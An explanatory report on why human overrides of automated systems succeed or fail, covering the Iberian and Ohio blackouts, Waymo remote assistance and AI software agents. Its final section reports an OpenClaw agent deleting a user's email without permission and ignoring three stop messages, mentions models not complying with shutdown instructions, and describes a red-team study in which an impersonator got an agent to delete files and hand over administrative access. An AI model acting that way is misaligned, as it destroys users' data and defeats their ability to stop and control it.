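Gouverneur's list of voltage controls shows why so much depended on people. Controllers had to manually connect and disconnect lines, reactors and capacitors, and adjust transformers. Generators and some power-electronic equipment can absorb or supply reactive power automatically, much faster than a control room can act.

On 28 April this automatic support was weak. Spanish rules required conventional plants, such as nuclear and gas, to adjust their reactive power to the voltage. They had to match the required amount at least 75% of the time, but several did not. There was no penalty for missing this target, and the rules did not specify how quickly plants had to respond. Solar and wind plants automatically adjusted their reactive power to their own output instead of the voltage, so when they cut generation at 12:32, they made the voltage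 rise worse.

The grid had one automatic defence, load shedding, that worked as designed. When a large power station fails, demand exceeds supply and frequency drops. Load shedding then disconnects blocks of customers at preset frequencies, without a human decision, until supply and demand balance again. It protects well against a power shortage, which would otherwise develop too quickly for people to respond.

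But the Iberian grid was failing because of high voltage. Frequency fell far enough to trigger load shedding only after many plants had disconnected. Load shedding started at about 12:33:19, when Spain and Portugal were already falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and it did not stop the remaining plants from disconnecting. Cutting off customers also tends to reduce the load on the lines, which raises voltage further, and it can disconnect solar panels on the same local circuits. In the panel's simulations, heavier spinning generators, which slow a drop in frequency, did not keep Spain and Portugal in step either.

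At 12:11, controllers had set the direct-current link to France to export a constant 1,000 MW, to help damp the oscillations. The link was still exporting under that command in the final seconds, when Spain was badly short of power. It was the last to fail.

Controllers could not have safely shut everything down, as Knight Capital could have, because a blackout was the harm they were trying to prevent. Restoring Spain's transmission grid took until about 4 a.m. the next day. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports the regulator's warning that nobody has fully tested the restoration process.

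### Red Eléctrica and the generating companies

After the final report, Red Eléctrica (2026) blamed the generators, saying that it "did not fail" itself and that no breach or conduct on its part caused the blackout. It listed the root causes as two oscillations, incorrect disconnections and generators' inadequate control of voltage.

The companies blame Red Eléctrica's planning. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), Marina Serrano, president of the generators' association aelec, says Red Eléctrica ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from the conventional plants best able to steady voltage. She also says Red Eléctrica had ignored repeated warnings of a structural weakness. Strategic Energy reports that a study aelec commissioned blamed too little capacity to absorb reactive power and poor management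 by Red Eléctrica.

Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten conventional units for voltage control on 28 April, but one in the south-west broke down the evening before. Red Eléctrica kept another unit running for part of the night, then assessed the grid in the morning and decided it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. According to Red Eléctrica (2025), it assumed in its planning that every unit would perform as the rules required. This resembles Boeing's assumption about pilots, although generators had a legal duty to comply and pilots responding to an unexplained fault did not. Even with that duty, a plan that fails when several plants fall short needs a margin or a way to check their performance.

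The earlier warnings strengthen the companies' case somewhat. Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026) describes a call on 31 January in which a utility's staff reported a sudden voltage drop to Red Eléctrica's control room. The record of the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of Spain's parliament, mentions further warnings in the days before the blackout and on the morning it happened. But none of the earlier episodes caused a collapse, and people who receive many warnings that no collapse follows have some reason to discount the next warning.

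The final report supports part of each account. The panel found no single cause and did not assign liability, but its simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The generators should have provided some of that reserve, and reactors that Red Eléctrica had left disconnected could have provided some too. Utilities objected that the panel included a Red Eléctrica representative, according to Insurance Journal (2025), but experts from Austria and Hungary led the 49-member panel.

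### What the panel recommended

A few of the panel's 22 recommendations would move fast decisions from the control room to equipment. The panel wants grid operators to automate shunt reactors, generators to respond to voltage instead of keeping a fixed ratio, and automatic defence plans to react to rapid changes in voltage as well as frequency. It also recommends that Spain keep its main grid between 380 and 420 kV, which would leave at least 15 kV before plants may disconnect. Grid operators would check that plants' protection settings follow the rules. Other recommendations cover data sharing, joint training and regular tests of restarting the grid after a blackout.

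Automatic reactors need a delay before they respond to a change in voltage. During the first oscillation, voltage swung by up to about 30 kV every 1.6 seconds, and a reactor that responded to each swing would have switched on and off continually. A ten-second delay would prevent this and still leave 47 of the 57 seconds. The delay could not be much longer, because the system needs time to connect several reactors and measure their effect.

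Controllers would still make the slower decisions, such as how many plants to run the next day. The panel wants them to have a live view of the remaining reactive power for these decisions, and monitors that can locate the source of an oscillation. Its recommendations are voluntary. Red Eléctrica's *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) reports that a new voltage-control service has already started.

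### Ohio, 2003: an hour without alarms

Spain's controllers had warnings all morning but less than a minute to react at the end. In Ohio on 14 August 2003, controllers at the utility FirstEnergy had about an hour, but they did not know that their alarm system had failed. The blackout that followed cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. A joint US-Canadian task force published its final report on the blackout in April 2004.

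The alarm software stopped working at 2:14 p.m. without any sign of failure, so the controllers took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major power lines sagged into trees and disconnected, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Just before 4:06, another major line disconnected under the load, and the failures spread across the region within minutes.

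The controllers had 61 minutes from the first of those three losses. The task force judged that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 could have prevented the wider blackout. Transmission delay and how fast the controllers could physically act hardly mattered, because the override failed at the first step, which was noticing the problem.

Silence from an alarm is useful evidence only if the alarm works. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a line fails in a given hour, and the alarm catches 99% of failures. An hour of silence then lowers the chance that a line has failed to about 0.01%. If the alarm is broken, the chance is still 1%, and it may be much higher on a hot afternoon with heavily loaded lines.

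The controllers did have other evidence. At 2:32, a neighbouring utility telephoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's staff had received no alarm for it and discounted the report. More calls followed as the lines failed. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the crashed servers but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

Twenty years before FirstEnergy's alarms failed, Bainbridge asked who would notice when an alarm stopped working. One answer is a separate device that receives a signal from the alarm software every few seconds and sounds a horn if the signal fails to arrive. The device has to run on different equipment, since a crash that silences the alarms could otherwise silence the horn too. The signal also has to pass through the alarm software itself, because a server can restart and report that it is running while the alarms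 still don't work, as FirstEnergy's did.

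## Robotaxi remote assistance, 2025–2026: signal delay, queues and a wrong answer

Remote agents who help driverless cars see the road only through a data link, so their view is always slightly out of date and can vanish. In the winter of 2025–26, this kind of help failed twice at Waymo, which runs about 3,000 robotaxis in the United States. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December, remote agents answered so late that stopped cars blocked streets, and an ambulance lost 40 minutes. In Austin on 12 January, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus drove past it after a remote agent gave a wrong answer. Transmission delay, which a US senator's investigation raised as a danger, probably caused neither failure.

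### Move, wait and look

The first experiments on delay were about mechanical arms in space, which engineers in the early 1960s expected people on Earth to operate. A signal takes five to six seconds to travel to the Moon and back through a relay satellite. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how long a simple task took when the operator saw the arm's movements late. Under some conditions, they could predict this time from measurements made without delay.

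The prediction worked because operators behaved so consistently. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reported that most of them spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made one movement, stopped until the picture showed the result, and then made the next. This is slow, but it avoids overshooting. An operator who keeps correcting during the delay is responding to an error she may already have fixed, so she goes too far and has to correct again.

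If a task takes *T*₀ seconds without delay, and the operator has to wait *n* times for a round trip of *d* seconds, the total is roughly

*T* = *T*₀ + *nd*.

A ten-second task with five waits and a delay of 3.5 seconds would therefore take about 27.5 seconds.

Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested the idea at MIT with an arm that could move and turn in every direction. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and placed a plate over a peg while watching a television picture delayed by 3.5 seconds. Black produced the delay by running videotape through two recorders about 67 centimetres apart. Completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. Positioning the object took a larger share of that time than it did without delay, because precise work requires more visual checks. The sample was small, but the results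 confirmed a pattern Ferrell had found with a simpler arm.

Even short delays change how people work. When the delay reached a quarter of a second, operators aligning a simulated space manipulator began to make a move, then wait to see its result before making the next. They took longer but were just as accurate. Waiting only adds time if the object stays still, as a block on a table does, but a car at 50 km/h travels another 14 metres during each second that its remote driver waits.

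### Remote driving at 300 milliseconds

In *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving? Sure, but Latency Matters* (2019), Stefan Neumeier and colleagues had 28 people drive a simulated car with a delay in several traffic situations. The participants already drove worse with a delay of about 300 milliseconds, and they became less confident in remote driving during the experiment. A varying delay did not consistently make them drive worse.

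*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his 2026 investigation, cites this study as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A simulator study with 28 people can show that driving gets worse, but not how many more crashes would follow. The figure is also easy to misapply, because companies usually quote the delay in one direction, while a driver experiences the whole loop, from turning the wheel to seeing the car turn. Delays of 150 milliseconds in each direction already add up to 300.

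Researchers have more recently tried to make remote driving stable despite the delay. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) distinguish delays in the network, in processing and in the vehicle's own controls, and add the operator's reaction time. Network delay alone can vary with location, congestion and weather. Ji and colleagues propose adding an "act-and-wait" strategy to the remote operator's control. The controller applies corrections for a short time, then pauses until their effect is visible, much as Ferrell's operators did without being told to.

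### Drones flown by satellite

Military drone crews have worked with longer delays for decades. A geostationary satellite orbits about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, so a signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to go up and back down. Sending video to the crew and a command back to the drone therefore takes at least 0.48 seconds. Video compression and relay stations add more, and crews of American Predator and Reaper drones have typically had a delay of one to two seconds.

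Such a delay is tolerable in cruise, when the autopilot holds height and course, but dangerous just before touchdown, when a pilot has to correct for each gust. The US Air Force solved this by stationing a separate crew near the runway to handle take-off and landing by direct radio. A crew in the United States flew the aircraft for the rest of the flight. Newer Reapers can take off and land automatically, so no person has to make the fast corrections.

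If the link breaks, the drone flies a route that its crew loaded beforehand, which gives them time to reconnect. This only partly substitutes for a safe state, and the backup can fail too. In September 2009, a Reaper over Afghanistan stopped responding to its crew and stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country's airspace. An Air Force pilot shot it down.

### Advice instead of steering

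Most robotaxi companies avoid delayed steering by not letting the distant person steer. They use remote assistance, in which a distant person answers the vehicle's questions while its software keeps control, rather than remote driving, in which the person controls the steering, brakes and accelerator over the link. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, compares remote assistance to a dispatcher advising a human truck driver about an unusual road closure. Aurora makes driverless trucks, and Markey's office published Aurora's letter with replies from six other companies.

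According to Waymo's letter, the car's software sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous situation, and Waymo's system assigns the request to an available agent with the right certification. The agent looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path. The software then determines whether to follow the advice, and the agent returns to a shared pool to wait for a request from another car. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

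Some companies keep a limited form of remote driving for emergencies. Tesla says in its letter that its operators can take direct control as a last resort. The car must be stationary when they start, and it cannot exceed 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has never used it outside training. Delay matters much less at low speed. During a signal round trip of 0.3 seconds, a car moves about 27 centimetres at 2 mph and 1.3 metres at 10 mph.

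Remote assistance also changes which steps of an override a person performs. Waymo's agents don't continuously monitor cars, so they avoid the long, uneventful watch in which Mackworth's observers missed signals. But the car's software has to detect the problem. If it makes a wrong prediction with high confidence, as Uber's did when it predicted that Elaine Herzberg would stay out of the car's lane, the car sends no request and no agent can help. An agent who receives a request has no memory of the last few minutes on that street. A driver in the car would have been there, although she may still need several seconds to take over.

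### The delays that companies reported

Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 and asked each for its average and worst-case delay. The figures below are one-way delays and come from the companies' replies and later correspondence with Markey's office.

| Company | Typical delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
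| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 back | None reported |
| Nuro | 200 | None reported |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from the Philippines (medians) | None reported |
| Zoox | None reported | 333 |

The figures are not strictly comparable, since Waymo gave medians and the companies may not have measured the same parts of the link. A typical delay is also a poor guide to safety. May Mobility has both the lowest typical delay in the table and the highest worst case, though its worst case may look bad only because most of its competitors did not report one.

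Waymo is the only one of the seven with agents abroad. It argued that physical distance matters much less than network distance, because its American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Markey's office replied that Waymo's own figures show a delay two-thirds longer from the Philippines. Distance explains at least half of the extra 100 milliseconds, since light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second and needs at least 55 milliseconds to cover the roughly 11,000 kilometres between San Francisco and Manila. Within the United States, distance adds only 10 or 20 milliseconds to a delay of 150, and differences elsewhere in the network can easily mask that.

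All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles request help. Waymo called the number a trade secret and said it was not material to understanding how well its software performs. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Motional gave no total, so those percentages don't show whether its cars request help less often or only for different reasons.

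Whether remote agents can answer in time depends more on the number of requests than on a 100-millisecond difference in signal delay. Each agent can handle only so many requests a minute, and outsiders cannot estimate how close a company is to that limit without knowing how many arrive.

### How far a car travels before the answer

At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres a second. It travels about 4 metres during a signal round trip of 0.3 seconds, which corresponds to Waymo's median for its American centres, and about 7 metres during one of 0.5 seconds, which corresponds to its median for the Philippines. If a person's answer takes five seconds in total, the car travels about 69 metres.

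The five-second figure is an assumption, because Waymo says only that the average time from request to advice, including transmission, is "a matter of seconds". On that assumption, moving every overseas agent to the United States would save 0.2 seconds and less than 3 of the 69 metres. Most of the time goes to assigning the request and to the agent's response.

A car normally stops before requesting help, so it does not travel those 69 metres while waiting for an answer. Motional wrote in its letter that its cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly during these interactions. Waymo's cars may request help while they can still proceed safely, and they keep driving themselves while they wait. Waymo says the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. It also says it does not use agents to avoid collisions, which would require an answer within a second or two.

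An agent's answer can go out of date even while the car is stopped. In five seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 7 metres, or about two traffic lanes. An agent may therefore approve a path that is clear when she looks at it but blocked when the car starts to move. To guard against this, the car needs to check the advice against its own sensors at the moment it acts. All seven companies say their vehicles would not carry out unsafe advice, and May Mobility also blocks commands that have expired.

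The companies say that if the link fails, the vehicle can reach a safe state by itself, usually by pulling over. Markey's office points out that this assumes the car can pull over without the help it requested. That assumption is reasonable for a car that has lost its connection on an ordinary street, but weaker for one that requested help because it could not determine where it was safe to go.

### Austin: a wrong answer to a stopped car

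NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the Austin incident that draws on video. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car drove past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind the Waymo did the same. No crash occurred.

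Six vehicles passed the bus illegally, the Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles. Until the agent answered, the Waymo had behaved better than any of the others. It had detected that it might have to wait, stopped, and requested a person's approval before moving. Consent mode worked as designed, and the car would probably have stayed where it was if nobody had replied. The override failed because the agent misunderstood the situation and approved a harmful action.

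Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a high-latency connection had delivered outdated information. A foreign licence and a high-latency connection are both unlikely explanations, because the agent was in Michigan, where Waymo has one of its American centres. Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its agents in the Philippines. The NTSB has not said what licence this agent held, so that question remains open.

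Delay is an even weaker explanation. The median one-way delay from an American centre is 150 milliseconds. The bus already had its signals on when the Waymo stopped, three cars went by before the prompt, and the stop arms were still out when the Waymo drove off. The video would have had to be many seconds old to show the bus without active signals. A frozen feed could cause such a lag, but the NTSB has not reported one.

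Several other explanations fit the known facts. The picture may have been too small or dim to show the lights clearly. The agent may have taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus was not loading, or may have hurried, since Waymo measures agents on both correctness and handling time. The question was also ambiguous, because "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Asking "Are any red lights flashing?" and "Is a stop arm out?" separately would have directed the agent to the details that mattered.

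The incident also shows a limit of the promise that a car will reject dangerous advice. A car can reject a path when its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much less able to reject the answer to a question that it sent because its sensors could not resolve it.

Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 60%, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

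(0.6 × 0.02) / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98) ≈ 0.03,

or about 3%. Software that proceeds at that level is treating the agent as reliable, which is the reason for having an agent. If it had been 99% sure that the signals were active, the chance after the same "No" would still be about 67%, and it should stay put. The car's check on its adviser is therefore weakest in exactly the cases where it needs advice.

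Even 3% may be too high when children are crossing, because a wrong "No" could kill someone, whereas a wrong "Yes" only delays the car by a few seconds. Requiring a second agent to confirm any "No" about a school bus would help less than it seems, because two people looking at the same poor picture can make the same mistake, as two Patriot batteries apparently did in Iraq.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had already opened an evaluation of Waymo in October 2025 for passing school buses, and in December Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. Better software cannot prevent this error if it still follows a person's wrong choice. In September 2026, the NTSB still listed the case as under investigation and had not determined a probable cause.

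### San Francisco: too many requests at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a March 2026 public hearing. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and emergency responders moved at least two of the cars.

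At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City officials also had trouble reaching Waymo, which in one case took almost an hour to respond.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But they sometimes sent an agent requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the power cut produced a "concentrated spike" of these requests. A backlog built up, and cars waited in already congested streets. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

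In consent mode, a car that gets no answer stays where it is. This is usually safe on a quiet street, but when hundreds of cars stop in traffic lanes, they can block ambulances and harm the patients inside. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Smith argues that a car has not reached an adequate safe state if it merely pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not. Smith has for years proposed a minimum standard for what counts as an adequate safe state.

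Smith also noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers the second car in a line cannot get it moving until someone frees the first. He suggested, while labelling it speculation, that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow well beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Waymo's later description of a backlog is consistent with this, but it does not show how the company ordered the requests.

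### Why waits grow steeply near full capacity

A simple queue explains how a system that had coped with smaller power cuts could fail in a large one. Suppose that requests arrive at random, that each takes an agent ten seconds on average, and that handling times vary widely. If a single agent is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait before she starts on a new request is

wait = 10 × ρ / (1 − ρ) seconds.

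A request waits ten seconds when the agent is busy 50% of the time and 90 seconds when she is busy 90% of the time. Waits rise so steeply because requests arrive in clusters, and the agent can catch up after a cluster only in her spare time. Going from 90% to 99% busy cuts her spare time from 10% to 1%, so clearing a cluster takes ten times as long.

Waymo pools its agents, which greatly shortens waits. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The table compares one agent with 70 who share a queue, using the same invented figure of ten seconds per request.

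| Share of time busy | Average wait with one agent | Average wait with 70 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 seconds | Almost none |
| 80% | 40 seconds | Less than 0.1 seconds |
| 90% | 90 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 95% | 190 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 99% | 16.5 minutes | 13 seconds |
| Over 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A large pool of agents is efficient, but its waiting times give little warning of an overload. Waits become annoying at half capacity with one agent but still look normal at 90% of capacity with 70. A manager who looks only at waiting times may therefore conclude that the team is too large.

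Seventy agents who take ten seconds per request can handle 420 requests a minute. Suppose 250 a minute arrive on a normal day, so agents are busy 60% of the time and cars hardly wait. If a power cut doubles the number to 500, the backlog grows by 80 a minute. After ten minutes, 800 cars are waiting, and a new request will take almost two minutes to reach an agent. A car that has waited two minutes at a dark junction may have traffic stopped behind it, including other robotaxis that then send their own requests.

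The table assumes that cars request help independently of one another. In normal traffic, a badly parked lorry that leads one car to request help doesn't affect a car across town. A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem in the same minute, so the average load over ordinary weeks is a poor guide to the staff needed during one. The actual numbers for 20 December remain unknown. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its stopped cars had obstructed traffic, its ratio of remote staff to cars, or when it would have more capacity.

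Transmission delay hardly matters beside such a queue, because an extra 0.2 seconds on each round trip is 0.2% of a 100-second wait. The system failed at getting a person's attention at all. A company can reduce the wait by hiring more agents, handling each request faster, or reducing how often the cars request help.

Waymo mainly chose to have its cars request confirmation less often. It said it had introduced the requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It also said new software would tell the cars about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights "more decisively". At the hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption and said it had also given its hotline staff more training and created a way to prioritise urgent problems.

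The change makes sense if most confirmations were unnecessary, and the 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could handle most dark junctions. But it removes a human check where the software is least certain. Waymo has not published how often agents answered "do not proceed" that day, a figure that would show how useful the check was.

Agents might avoid mistakes like the one in Austin by looking more carefully. But if they took 15 seconds per request instead of ten, the 70 agents' capacity would fall from 420 requests a minute to 280, and a surge would overwhelm them sooner. Waymo could limit the extra care to questions where a wrong answer is dangerous, such as those about school buses and emergency scenes, and let the software decide the rest.

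### California's limits of 30 seconds and two minutes

California has set time limits for part of this problem. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced regulations on 28 April 2026 to implement a law the state had passed before the power cut. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

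California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company that deploys driverless cars to certify that it has a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and enough staff to answer calls within 30 seconds. An official standing beside a car must be able to reach remote staff within 30 seconds through a voice device on the vehicle. The staff who answer must know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

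Officials can also send an "emergency geofencing message", which identifies an area that driverless cars must leave or avoid. Under the statute, reproduced on FindLaw, the company then has two minutes to send that direction to its fleet. The limit does not cover clearing the area, which could take much longer if the streets are full. A car that has stalled because it cannot find a safe way forward may be unable to leave, so officials will sometimes still need the power to move it themselves.

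A 30-second limit is hard for a small team to meet. If one person answers the hotline and calls average five minutes, the queueing formula for a single agent shows that the average wait stays within 30 seconds only if that person is busy less than about 9% of the time. Even then, some callers would wait much longer. Emergency calls also come in clusters, as they did in San Francisco, where Waymo said the surge in remote requests had delayed its hotline answers too. To meet the limit in a disaster, a company needs dedicated hotline staff or agents it can switch immediately from other work.

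The 30-second limits apply to calls from emergency officials. They don't limit how long a stopped car may wait for an agent to answer its own request, which is where the trouble began in San Francisco. Other parts of the regulations could help indirectly. Companies must describe what their cars do when the communication link fails and must report immobilised vehicles. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, operating area or hours. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company whose cars enter a closed emergency zone may have its permit restricted or suspended.

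The federal government has so far relied on warnings. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency services, according to Mondaq (2026). The agency asked for proposed solutions but set no performance standard. Kevin Mullin, a California congressman, then introduced a bill that would apply similar limits of 30 seconds and two minutes nationwide, with civil penalties for companies that exceed them.

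## AI software agents, 2025–2026: stop orders that came late or were misread

Unlike a Waymo car, which stays where it is when its remote staff don't answer, an AI software agent usually keeps working until it finishes its task or someone stops it. Its user often tries to stop it by typing a message. In February 2026, a safety researcher at Meta sent her agent three such messages while it was deleting her email, but none worked. The same month, researchers reported the opposite error, in which an agent accepted a shutdown order from a stranger who had copied its owner's name.

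### How an agent runs

An agent of this kind consists mainly of a language model and a program around it. The model reads text and produces more text, which may include a request such as "search the inbox". The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop can repeat every few seconds for hours. The law professor Oren Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that a model's request to delete an email takes effect only when the program that holds the email account executes it.

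If the program recognises a typed "stop" as a command, it ends the run. Otherwise, it adds the message to the text the model reads at its next step, along with the original task and everything that has happened since. Then whether the agent stops depends on how the model interprets the message. In laboratory experiments, models have not always complied with shutdown instructions, even explicit ones.

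Other ways of stopping an agent do not depend on the model's interpretation.

| Way of stopping | What carries it out | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| A message in ordinary words | The model, if it interprets the message as an order to stop | Everything |
| An exact stop phrase | The agent's program | Background processes that the agent started |
| Ending the program on its computer | The computer's operating system | Processes on other computers |
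| Revoking access to an account | The service that holds the account | Anything that doesn't use that account |

The more reliable ways to stop an agent usually take longer. Typing a stop message on a phone takes a few seconds, but ending the program may require the user to reach the computer it runs on.

### Three stop messages and a run to the computer

OpenClaw is a free program that connects a language model to a user's messaging apps, files and online accounts. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran it on a Mac mini. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. She then told it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so.

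The agent started deleting anyway. Willison (2026), a software blogger, reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation, which shows the time of each message.

| Time | Yue's message or action |
|---|---|
| 6:00 p.m. | Asks the agent what it is doing |
| 6:01 p.m. | "Do not do that" |
| 6:02 p.m. | "Stop don't do anything" |
| 6:03 p.m. | "STOP OPENCLAW" |
| Later | Runs to the Mac mini and ends the agent's processes |

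Between her messages, the agent kept issuing commands to clear the inbox. A note in one command described a "nuclear option" of deleting everything older than 15 February except emails on a list to keep. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the loss at hundreds of emails, but software wrote that summary.

Yue traced the error to compaction. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When the conversation and data exceed this limit, the program replaces older text with a shorter summary. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a photograph as a JPEG, which discards detail to make the file smaller. According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which removed her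 original instruction. The agent still had the task of cleaning up the inbox, but not the condition that it should wait.

Yue had set up consent mode, but only her sentence in the chat enforced it. Once that sentence was gone, the agent was in veto mode and would delete emails unless she stopped it. Nobody had chosen this change, and her screen did not show it. She noticed the problem, understood it and sent an order within a minute or so, but her vetoes also failed, at the step where the agent had to read them.

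The evidence is one person's account and a screenshot. PC Gamer (2026) questioned whether the episode was real, because Yue never sent the single word "stop". But someone who has spent weeks giving an agent instructions in full sentences might well keep doing so in an emergency. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said her success with the test inbox had made her overconfident. A test inbox too small to trigger compaction could not have exposed this failure.

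After the deletions, the agent wrote that it would save Yue's rule in a memory file that survives compaction. This is better than leaving the rule in the chat, but the model still has to follow it. Restricting the agent's access to the account would be more reliable. With permission to read her email but not change it, the agent could have suggested deletions but not made them, even if it lost or ignored her instruction. Yue would then have had to delete the emails herself or briefly grant wider access.

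### Which words count as a stop

One person replied to Yue that the word "stop" alone would have ended the run. OpenClaw's code supports this. Before the change recorded in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the program recognised the command "/stop" and six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The word had to be the whole message, so the program would have passed "STOP OPENCLAW" to the model as ordinary text. The developers also added support for punctuation at the end, which suggests that even "STOP!" might have failed.

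The change added 14 phrases, including two of Yue's three messages. The release notes for a version released within days of her post also list the third, "do not do that", and stop words in several other languages (OpenClaw, 2026).

The new list would have caught all three of her messages, but it covers only the phrases its developers thought of, just as a simulator may present only the faults its builders thought of. The model would still have to interpret a message such as "Stop deleting my email". The developers cannot end the run whenever a message contains "stop", because a user might want the agent to find out where a bus stops.

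OpenClaw's current user guide, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, describes another option, a setting that makes any new message abort the current run and start a fresh one. By default, a message sent during a run reaches the model at its next step. With the abort setting, Yue's question at 6:00 would have interrupted the deletions before she gave an order. However, a helpful comment would also interrupt the work, and the new run could repeat the mistake if the model still lacked the lost instruction.

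Other products separate commands from conversation. According to Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands*, users of Claude Tag trigger a fixed action, such as restarting a stuck session, by mentioning Claude and then typing an exact word that begins with an exclamation mark. People are unlikely to type such a command by accident, but they have to remember it when they are alarmed. With a visible button, they don't have to remember a word. OpenClaw had one on its browser page, but Yue was using a messaging app on her phone.

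### A shutdown order from a stranger

A program that recognises every stop order must still identify the sender. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had 20 AI researchers spend two weeks looking for weaknesses in a group of OpenClaw agents. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and had email, file access and an account on the chat service Discord.

A researcher who did not own the agent Ash changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where the researcher had already made suspicious requests, Ash refused to comply because the researcher's Discord user ID had not changed with the name. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the display name and tone as proof of ownership.

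According to the paper's summary, Ash complied with orders to shut down, delete files and give someone else administrative access. But according to the caption beside the screenshot, it only began preparing a shutdown. Bau Lab (2026), the research group's website, lists the agent's new name, the overwritten files and the change of administrator, but no shutdown. The evidence for a takeover is therefore stronger than the evidence for a completed shutdown, although Perez describes the shutdown as a fact. Several other researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed, so the case shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

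Ash received the order promptly and correctly understood it as an order to shut down, but did not correctly check whether the sender had the authority to give it. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's fixed user ID to the agent's standing instructions. This would help on Discord, but many other services have no equivalent ID, and the model would still have to compare the IDs correctly. A more reliable design would have the program check the sender before the model reads the message.

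OpenClaw's program had a similar gap. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026), a security notice from 2 March, warned that unauthorised senders could disrupt an agent's work by using its stop phrases. Version 2026.3.1 fixed this by checking the sender. The developers made this fix within about a week of making the agent easier for its owner to stop.

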